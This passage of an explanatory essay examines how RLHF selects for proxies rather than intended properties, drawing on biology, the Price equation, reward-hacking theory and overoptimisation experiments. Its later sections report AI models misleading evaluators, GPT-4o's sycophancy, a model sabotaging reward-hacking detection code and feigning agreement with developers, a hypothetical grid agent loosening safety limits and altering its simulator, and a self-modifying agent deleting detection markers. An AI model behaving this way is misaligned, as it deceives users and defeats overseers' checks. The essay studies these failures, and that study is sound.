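Butlin's account has stricter conditions for saying that the summariser's goal is accuracy. The summariser would have to learn from the later effects of its outputs, and RLHF may or may not train it this way. The reward it learned to increase would also have to be accuracy itself. Using a reward model that usually scores accurate summaries higher doesn't meet this second condition, because the reward is still the score.

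If functions come from intention, the summariser had its function as soon as people built it to summarise posts, and RLHF could not have given it that function. The developer would then have to claim that the summariser performs its function better than some alternative. The designers' intention determines what to measure, but it isn't evidence that the summariser does well. Raters preferred the RLHF summaries to the human-written ones, which is better evidence, but it is still evidence about what raters prefer.

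On the causal-role account, the developer could say only that RLHF changed the summariser so that certain parts now contribute more to accurate summaries. Researchers could check this by switching those parts off before and after RLHF and comparing how many mistakes this causes each time. They could not tell from the result whether any of those mistakes was a malfunction.

If fine-tuning directs a model towards human beliefs, as the ICML paper argues, the summariser would be adapted to accuracy only as far as the raters had understood the posts correctly. A developer could help raters understand the posts by giving them more time and asking them to point to the sentence in the post that supports each claim in the summary. These steps could change what the training algorithm rewards without changing the algorithm itself.

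## How does selection for a proxy differ from adaptation to a function?

Training rewards whichever property of a summary raises the score, but when several properties occur together, it can be hard to tell which one that is. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the problem with his young son's toy. *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes his description of a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes in them. The holes are largest at the top and smallest at the bottom, so shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls to the lowest level. *From Toys to Games* explains that the balls also differ in colour. If all the smallest balls are green, the lowest level fills with green balls, but because they got there by being small, there is selection for smallness and only selection of greenness.

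Biologists face the same problem with pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. In the earlier example of animals that moved into the trees, selection for larger bodies could also have changed their limbs if the same genes affected both.

### By-products

Some by-products are harder to separate from the selected trait than the green of the balls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often trace the debate over adaptationism to a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin known as "Spandrels". The title refers to the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of San Marco in Venice. Setting a dome on round arches always creates these spaces, though mosaics fill the ones in San Marco so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them for the pictures. A toymaker could easily paint the small balls red, but an architect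 couldn't keep the arches and dome and leave out the spandrels.

Both kinds of by-product could occur in the Reddit summariser. Covering more of a post usually takes more words, so some extra length is an unavoidable by-product. A confident tone is more like the green paint, since a writer can state the same facts confidently or hesitantly.

Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider explanations of this sort before, or at least alongside, explanations by selection. When a selection model fails to fit the data, an adaptationist typically looks for a better selection model, whereas a pluralist may take the failure as evidence that something other than selection was at work. AI researchers can fall into the adaptationist's habit too. An odd mannerism in a summariser might have come along with something else that raters liked, or be left over from pretraining, but researchers can nearly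 always think of a reason why raters might have liked the mannerism itself.

### What does the frog detect?

A frog snaps at any small, dark thing that moves past it. In a pond most of these things are flies, so the habit keeps the frog fed, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. When it does, its visual system has made a mistake if the system's function is to detect food, but has worked correctly if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things. Among the frog's ancestors, those that detected small, dark, moving things also detected food, so a record of which frogs survived would fit either function.

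Sober's distinction helps only up to a point. Flies benefited frogs because they were nutritious, not because they were dark. If dark things had stopped being nutritious, snapping at them would have stopped helping frogs. But darkness and movement explain how frogs got the benefit, because they triggered the snap. Frogs would not have eaten a pale, motionless fly. Some philosophers describe the function in terms of the benefit, and others in terms of what the visual system can respond to. More facts about frogs wouldn't settle this disagreement, since both sides can accept the same causal history.

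The same gap can arise in a trained network. In the earlier example, every training post states its main point in the first sentence, so a network can earn full reward by just shortening that sentence, even if the reward depends only on conveying the main point. Training has then selected for conveying the main point, because that caused the reward, but the network has acquired a rule about first sentences.

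### What interventions can settle

Suppose every accurate summary in training also sounds confident and scores 2.0, while every inaccurate one sounds hesitant and scores 0.9. These scores fit a reward for accuracy and a reward for confidence equally well. A million more summaries of the same two kinds wouldn't help us tell which is being rewarded, because the accurate summaries would still be the confident ones.

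But the developer still has the reward model, and can write summaries of the two missing kinds and score them. The results might look like this (all four scores are invented):

| | Sounds confident | Sounds hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Inaccurate | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Changing only the tone moves the score by 0.9, and changing only the accuracy moves it by 0.2. Training therefore selected mainly for confidence, and accurate summaries became common mostly because they sounded confident.

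This test is an intervention, which changes one property and holds the others fixed. Selection for a property is a matter of cause and effect, so an intervention can answer a question that can't be answered from the training record. With the toy, one could paint a large ball green and shake the cylinder again. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which made it false without changing its length or tone much.

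Showing the edited summaries to raters would reveal whether the preference for confidence came from them or arose in the reward model. Repeating the training with a reward that ignores tone would show whether the reward for confidence produced the summariser's present style. The test with posts that make their main point at the end would show which rule the summariser follows now, but not which property the reward favoured. If a by-product is unavoidable, it may be impossible to vary it separately from the favoured property. For example, no one can write a five-word summary that covers ten points to test whether raters like the coverage or the length.

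### The covariance with the proxy

The Price equation shows how much an intended property gains or loses when selection acts on a proxy. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, an essay published two decades after his death, argued for a general theory that would cover chemical and sociological selection as well as genetic selection. His equation applies to answers as easily as to wolves. Let w be an answer's proxy score and a its accuracy. If each answer's share of the population grows in proportion to its score, and copying an answer doesn't change it, the average accuracy changes in one round by

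Δā = Cov(w, a) / w̄

where w̄ is the average score. Accuracy has no influence of its own in this formula. It improves only if the more accurate answers also tend to have higher scores.

Take four answers that begin equally common. Their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their accuracies are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Rounds of selection | Share with score 1 (accuracy 0.2) | Share with score 2 (0.6) | Share with score 3 (0.9) | Share with score 4 (0.5) | Mean score | Mean accuracy |
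|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.50 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 3.00 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 3% | 13% | 30% | 53% | 3.33 | 0.623 |
| 3 | 1% | 8% | 27% | 64% | 3.54 | 0.613 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 0.500 |

At the start, the mean of w × a is 1.525, and the mean score times the mean accuracy is 2.5 × 0.55 = 1.375. The covariance is the difference, 0.15. Dividing it by the mean score gives 0.06, so mean accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.61. In the third round the covariance is negative and mean accuracy falls. After seven rounds it is 0.547, lower than before selection began, although the mean score has risen in every round.

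The answers themselves stay the same throughout. Early on, selection mostly removes the answer with a score of 1, which is the least accurate. Once that answer is almost gone, selection mainly replaces the answer scoring 3 with the answer scoring 4, which is less accurate. A developer who measured the correlation between score and accuracy at the start would have found a respectable 0.54 and could not have predicted the later decline from it. The over-trained Reddit summarisers showed the same kind of rise and fall.

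In the comparative sense, the final population is adapted to the score, since no other answer scores higher, but not to accuracy, since the answer that scored 3 is much more accurate. The table doesn't show whether there was ever selection for accuracy. If accuracy helped cause the scores, there was selection for it. If the accurate answers scored well for some other reason, there was only selection of accuracy, even during the two rounds in which accuracy improved.

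### Searching towards the wrong target

The four answers were all present from the start, but a system can also search for new behaviour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when an evaluator guides this search towards the wrong target.

In their model, each generation faces one of two environmental states, and everyone faces the same one. One action succeeds in the first state, which has probability p, and the other action succeeds in the second. Individuals that choose the successful action all leave the same number of offspring, and the rest leave none. A lineage is a line of descent whose members in any one generation all choose the first action with the same probability f. A lineage that always chose the first action would die out the first time the other state occurred. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest when f equals p. The growth it loses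 by using any other f is its regret:

R_p(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between the probabilities of the two states and those of the two actions.

Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that p goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the population belongs to a lineage that still uses 0.4. Its regret is 0.081, which means it typically grows about 8% less per generation than the best possible lineage. A second, smaller lineage already uses the correct value of 0.6 and keeps it.

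In each generation, the larger lineage produces several variants of its behaviour, which move random distances towards the evaluator's target. The evaluator picks the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. For example, if the target is 0.2 and the lineage starts at 0.4, the best variant might move a quarter of the way, to 0.35. If learning then closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the next generation starts at 0.335.

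Theorem 5 describes where this leads if the target differs from both the true optimum and the starting value, and the correct lineage has some members at the start:

- Measured against the evaluator's target, the searching lineage's regret falls exponentially towards zero. It falls as fast as it would with the correct target, and faster if the lineage tries more variants.
- The searching lineage's true regret approaches R_p(target), which is greater than zero.
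- The true regret of the whole population still falls to zero, at a long-run exponential rate of 2R_p(target).

Applying the regret formula to three possible targets gives the following values for the searching lineage:

| Evaluator's target | Regret measured against the target | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 0.020 to 0 | Falls from 0.081 to 0.020 |
| 0.2 | Falls from 0.092 to 0 | Rises from 0.081 to 0.382 |
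| 0.8 | Falls from 0.335 to 0 | Falls from 0.081 to 0, then rises to 0.105 |

The evaluator's measure improves steadily in all three cases. With a target of 0.5, the search is worthwhile even though the target is wrong. With a target of 0.2, the search does harm from the start. With a target of 0.8, the lineage moves past the true optimum, so stopping earlier would have been better. More variants would only bring the lineage to the same end point sooner.

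The population recovers because its two lineages compete in the real environment, where the evaluator doesn't affect reproduction. The correct lineage leaves more descendants and eventually takes over. Suppose it starts as one individual in 10,000. Against a lineage that has settled at 0.2, it has a growth advantage of 0.382 per generation and would need about 24 generations to reach half the population. Against a lineage at 0.5, the advantage is only 0.020 and it would need about 460. The population therefore takes much longer to correct a small error in the target than a large one.

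A developer who trains a single network has no correct lineage to replace it with. In the model, a correct lineage that starts with no members never gains any, so the regret remains. Real outcomes also have no direct effect on the network, because the training updates depend on the evaluator's score. A developer could try to supply what is missing by keeping several differently trained networks and replacing the current one when another does better in use. This would help only if at least one of them behaved well and the developer judged them by real outcomes. Letting users choose might not be enough, since they might choose the network that flatters them.

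### Proxies that can never mislead

It would be safer to have a proxy that never goes up when the true reward goes down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J̃(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

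J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

A proxy is unhackable over a set of policies if switching from any policy in the set to one that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. This holds whatever route training takes through the set.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't. This proxy gives no credit for some improvements, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

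This changes if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its average true reward is 1.5 and its average proxy reward is 0.5. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both measures, so the worse policy now scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. If the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions probabilistically, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. In all other cases, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies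 that already do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. The result is relevant to language models because they assign probabilities to their outputs.

However, the definition requires only that a harmful improvement exist, not that training would find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for this reason, and suggest looking for proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward. Under the resulting definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

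The proxy in the covariance table is hackable under both definitions. Choosing the answer with the highest score gives an accuracy of 0.5, while choosing at random gives 0.55. If the answer with a score of 4 had an accuracy of 0.7 instead, choosing at random would give 0.6. The proxy would still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because an answer with an accuracy of 0.7 would score higher than one with an accuracy of 0.9. It would not be hackable under the later definition, because choosing the highest score would give a higher accuracy than choosing at random.

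### From disappointing to catastrophic

Neither definition covers how bad the results of maximising a proxy could be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. They contrast such objectives with ones based directly on the system's actions, for instance on how closely those actions match what a person did.

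Their definition of catastrophe compares a robot controlled by an untrained network with a superintelligent robot that has a random objective. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second would do everything it could to achieve its objective, and might leave a world nobody would want. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two robots.

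The main theorem concerns how much the designer has to communicate. To keep the average true reward at or above a threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [ V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the average true reward from maximising the best objective chosen in ignorance, plus half a standard deviation. The other quantity, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. A rater's choice between two summaries supplies at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons for the Reddit summariser would fall far short, though its pretraining text also contained information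 about what people value.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent finds a policy that exactly maximises the proxy.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.
- The true rewards are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about.

The independence assumption is the least realistic. It implies that knowing how bad one blackout would be is no help in judging a slightly longer one, whereas developers train reward models to generalise. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward within each group, but the reward of one group still provides no information about another. Here p is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p could still be tiny, but their calculation assumes that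 the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

This doesn't fit the summariser. A post has many accurate summaries, and a capable system can nearly always write one. With p close to 1, the theorem requires only about 2.3 bits, which is no obstacle. The theorem is more worrying for systems that act on a large scale over a long time. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid, with a reward for fewer outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

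The theorem also describes an agent that maximises its objective while deployed. Developers usually stop training a system before they deploy it, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a frozen system would be safe.

### When do imperfect proxies help?

A fair objection is that developers use imperfect proxies all the time, and these usually help. RLHF improved the Reddit summaries compared with using no reward model. The theorems don't contradict this. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be useful in their setting. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a mixture of the best uninformed policies. If some of these policies may turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can communicate, there is a proxy and a penalty strength with which the agent does better than they do. The result doesn't guarantee that any given proxy is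 useful.

A more practical condition uses the covariance between score and accuracy. The optimum under the KL penalty reweights the starting outputs by exp(r/β), so as 1/β increases, average accuracy changes at a rate equal to the current covariance. If the covariance is positive at the start, a small enough amount of optimisation must raise average accuracy.

Any amount of optimisation is safe under a stronger condition, which is that the average accuracy of outputs at each score never falls as the score rises. Favouring higher scores then cannot lower overall accuracy, as long as outputs with the same score are treated alike. The four answers break this condition only at the top, where accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

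Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches compatible conclusions about RLHF. If the reward equals the true quality q, RLHF improves the results at every strength of the penalty, for any measure of value that doesn't fall as quality rises. He then considers a reward that mixes quality with a spurious feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

If s is unrelated to quality among the starting outputs, RLHF still raises the average quality, though less than it would with a perfect reward. If s tends to be high where quality is low, it can cancel or reverse the benefit, especially when the penalty is weak. The relation between s and quality may also differ between the preference data and deployment. Gans gives an example in which the reward appears to predict quality in training, yet RLHF lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

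Rare outputs are a particular problem because they hardly affect a correlation measured before training. Suppose that one output in a million is worthless but scores 2 points more than the others, which are all equally good and score the same. With β = 0.5, its probability at the optimum is the original one in a million multiplied by e⁴, or about 0.005%. With β = 0.2 it is about 2%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.8%. Best-of-n sampling with four answers would return it only about four times in a million. Someone who tested the system with β = 0.5 would probably never see this output and would have no reason to expect trouble from a weaker penalty.

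So the optimists are right about light optimisation when better outputs generally score higher, and about heavier optimisation if this remains true among the highest scores. The pessimists are right when a system can find outputs that score well for bad reasons and the penalty is too weak to keep it away from them. To find out which case applies, developers would need people to judge the highest-scoring outputs carefully, and to do so again each time they increase the optimisation. They could also correct the reward model as they go, whereas the catastrophe theorem assumes that the proxy is fixed in advance.

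## What do experiments show when the training signal is a proxy?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes experiments at OpenAI that measured over-optimisation, in which further gains on a proxy come with losses on whatever the proxy stands for. Rechecking high-scoring outputs at every level of optimisation would have taken many thousands of human judgments, so the experiments used a reward model in place of human judges.

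### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which Gao and colleagues called the "gold" model. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimised a language model against a single proxy in each run, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model only to score the results. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

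Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. For best-of-n sampling they calculated this divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Two curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

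R is the change in the gold score since the start. The numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to the data, and they differ between the two methods and between proxies. Broadly, a describes how fast the gold score rises early on, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n (both values are invented). The gold score rises by 1.25 to its peak at d = a/2b = 2.5, then returns to its starting level at d = a/b = 5. Reaching the peak means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, so best-of-n sampling would rarely get that far. Reinforcement learning can move much further, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

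Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it using results up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement-learning formula holds for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy began with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost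 the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty had an effect like stopping training early. It made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

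variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of any gain in the proxy score is also a gain in the gold score. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell in their experiments mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

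This suggests collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final gold score by b d log k if a and b stayed the same. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

Compared with the other policies from the same run, the policy where the gold score peaks is adapted to the gold score, and the last policy is adapted to the proxy. A developer who could see only the proxy score would choose the last policy.

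### Do newer methods and models behave differently?

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods use no separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments of the answers replace the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support the claim that quality rises and then falls more strongly than they support any exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A survey of the later literature, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the same general pattern across RLHF, direct preference optimisation and methods that select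 among finished answers.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They began with a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In this model, the average gain in gold reward can be at most

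σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p is the probability that a given answer is a suitable response to a given prompt.

With σ = 1, an invented p of 0.01, and the 64,832 comparisons used for the Reddit summariser, the gain can't exceed 2 if K is 2. The limit rises to about 3.8 when K reaches 7.2, and moving the policy further doesn't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to about 4.4. So a developer with little preference data should not let the policy move far, and more data justifies only slightly more movement. The formula gives only an upper limit, and an over-optimised policy's actual gain can be well below it.

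Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted dependence on M with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared the answers in pairs. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of selection.

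This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Under the fitted formula, going from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons would raise the peak only about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000, though both are 500-fold increases.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. With the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, a fit statistically indistinguishable from that of the preferred formula. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root fit significantly better. The results were similar when the team reweighted the answers by the exponential of the proxy's score, as in the KL-penalty optimum, instead of keeping only the best. They were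 also similar when random noise changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was less close.

These results support the older finding that more preference data raises the peak, and they add an estimate of how slowly the peak rises. They don't show that the reinforcement-learning curve holds for the newer models, because Aouad and colleagues selected among answers that a fixed model had generated and didn't train a policy.

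### Approval without correctness

A gold model can reveal a gap between the proxy and its source of labels, but not a gap between people's approval and the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the second gap using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a different model of the same size wrote programs.

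For the question-answering task, the team used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, they lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated human evaluators. In a pilot study, the evaluators usually ran a few simple tests, so the team set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests available and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

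Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Wen and colleagues calculated false-positive rates, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before and after RLHF | All evaluation errors before and after RLHF |
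|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time in a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

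Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that had little to do with its answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. After RLHF, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it tended to fail the first test an evaluator wrote.

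Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading behaviour.

### What happens when the model can read the passage?

A later check of the code changes what the question-answering results mean. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training program had cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they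 could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

Under these conditions, the model could produce many persuasive answers but almost no informed ones, so reinforcement learning had few correct answers to reward other than lucky guesses. When the critics repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then gave the full passages to both the policy and the general reward model. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose during RLHF from 49%, about chance, to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. This is a success for preference training, because the reward model had learned from people's general preferences and the researchers measured accuracy with a separate answer key. It suggests that a reward for approval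 can improve accuracy when the policy can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it.

The critics' own results don't quite support their claim that the missing text caused all of the original reward hacking (high reward earned in a way the designers did not intend). When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why accuracy failed to improve, but the older model or the way it was prompted must have contributed to the slight decline.

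A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that many developers also shorten their training texts and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates a person with too little time to read it. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because few people could read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, which needs the text to find the answer.

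The programming results are less affected. The training program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these two factors explained most of the effect. They repeated only one of the question-answering experiments and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers after this kind of training, but a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

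### The GPT-4o update

The ICLR Blogposts critics accept that developers have accidentally produced misleading models when they trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly on feedback from users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

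OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 2 on the main signal and 1 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer gets 1.8 and the flattering one 1.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the frank answer gets 1.6 and the flattering one 1.8, so training would start to favour flattery although neither answer has changed. (OpenAI has not given its actual weights, and these numbers are invented.)

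Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts.

The trial was not an independent check on the training. OpenAI's user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings would be expected to do well. Deciding to release the update was another round of selection, this time between whole networks, and it favoured much the same property as the training had. The testers were using a different standard, so their doubts were informative even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

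The case shows that a model over-optimised for approval can get through a large developer's checks, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not include results from the same update without the new reward. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations may sometimes have made sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, although people can stay satisfied with bad advice for years if they never learn it was bad.

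### Cheating on tests

Automated tests of a program are also a proxy, because a model may pass them without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards this kind of cheating.

The team first made sure that the model could discover the cheats. They took a pretrained model and either trained it further on invented documents that described ways to cheat, or described the cheats in its instructions. One cheat was to end the program with a code that means "success" before the tests could report a failure. The team then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheats.

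The model learned to cheat, as the team expected, and at the same time began to misbehave in situations where there were no tests to pass. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had malicious plans, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

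In other runs, researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same tricks earned reward with and without these instructions, so a difference in what was rewarded can't explain the change in behaviour elsewhere. One plausible explanation is that, in the text a model learns from, cheating goes together with other kinds of bad behaviour when it is against the developers' wishes but not when it is permitted.

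The sabotage resembles a biological by-product. There was selection for passing the tests and, at most, selection of a general willingness to act against the developers. The two no longer occurred together when the researchers changed the instructions, so the willingness was more like the green paint on the small balls than like a spandrel, which is an unavoidable by-product. The experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

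A system called the Darwin Gödel Machine provides a simpler case of cheating. Lo and Zhao describe it as a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, and later generations build on the changes that did well in evaluations. Zhang and colleagues, who published the system in 2025, once used it to try to stop agents from sometimes claiming to have used a tool, such as one that runs tests, and making up the results. A scoring program detected the made-up results using special markers in the agents' logs. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers, which prevented detection without fixing the fault.

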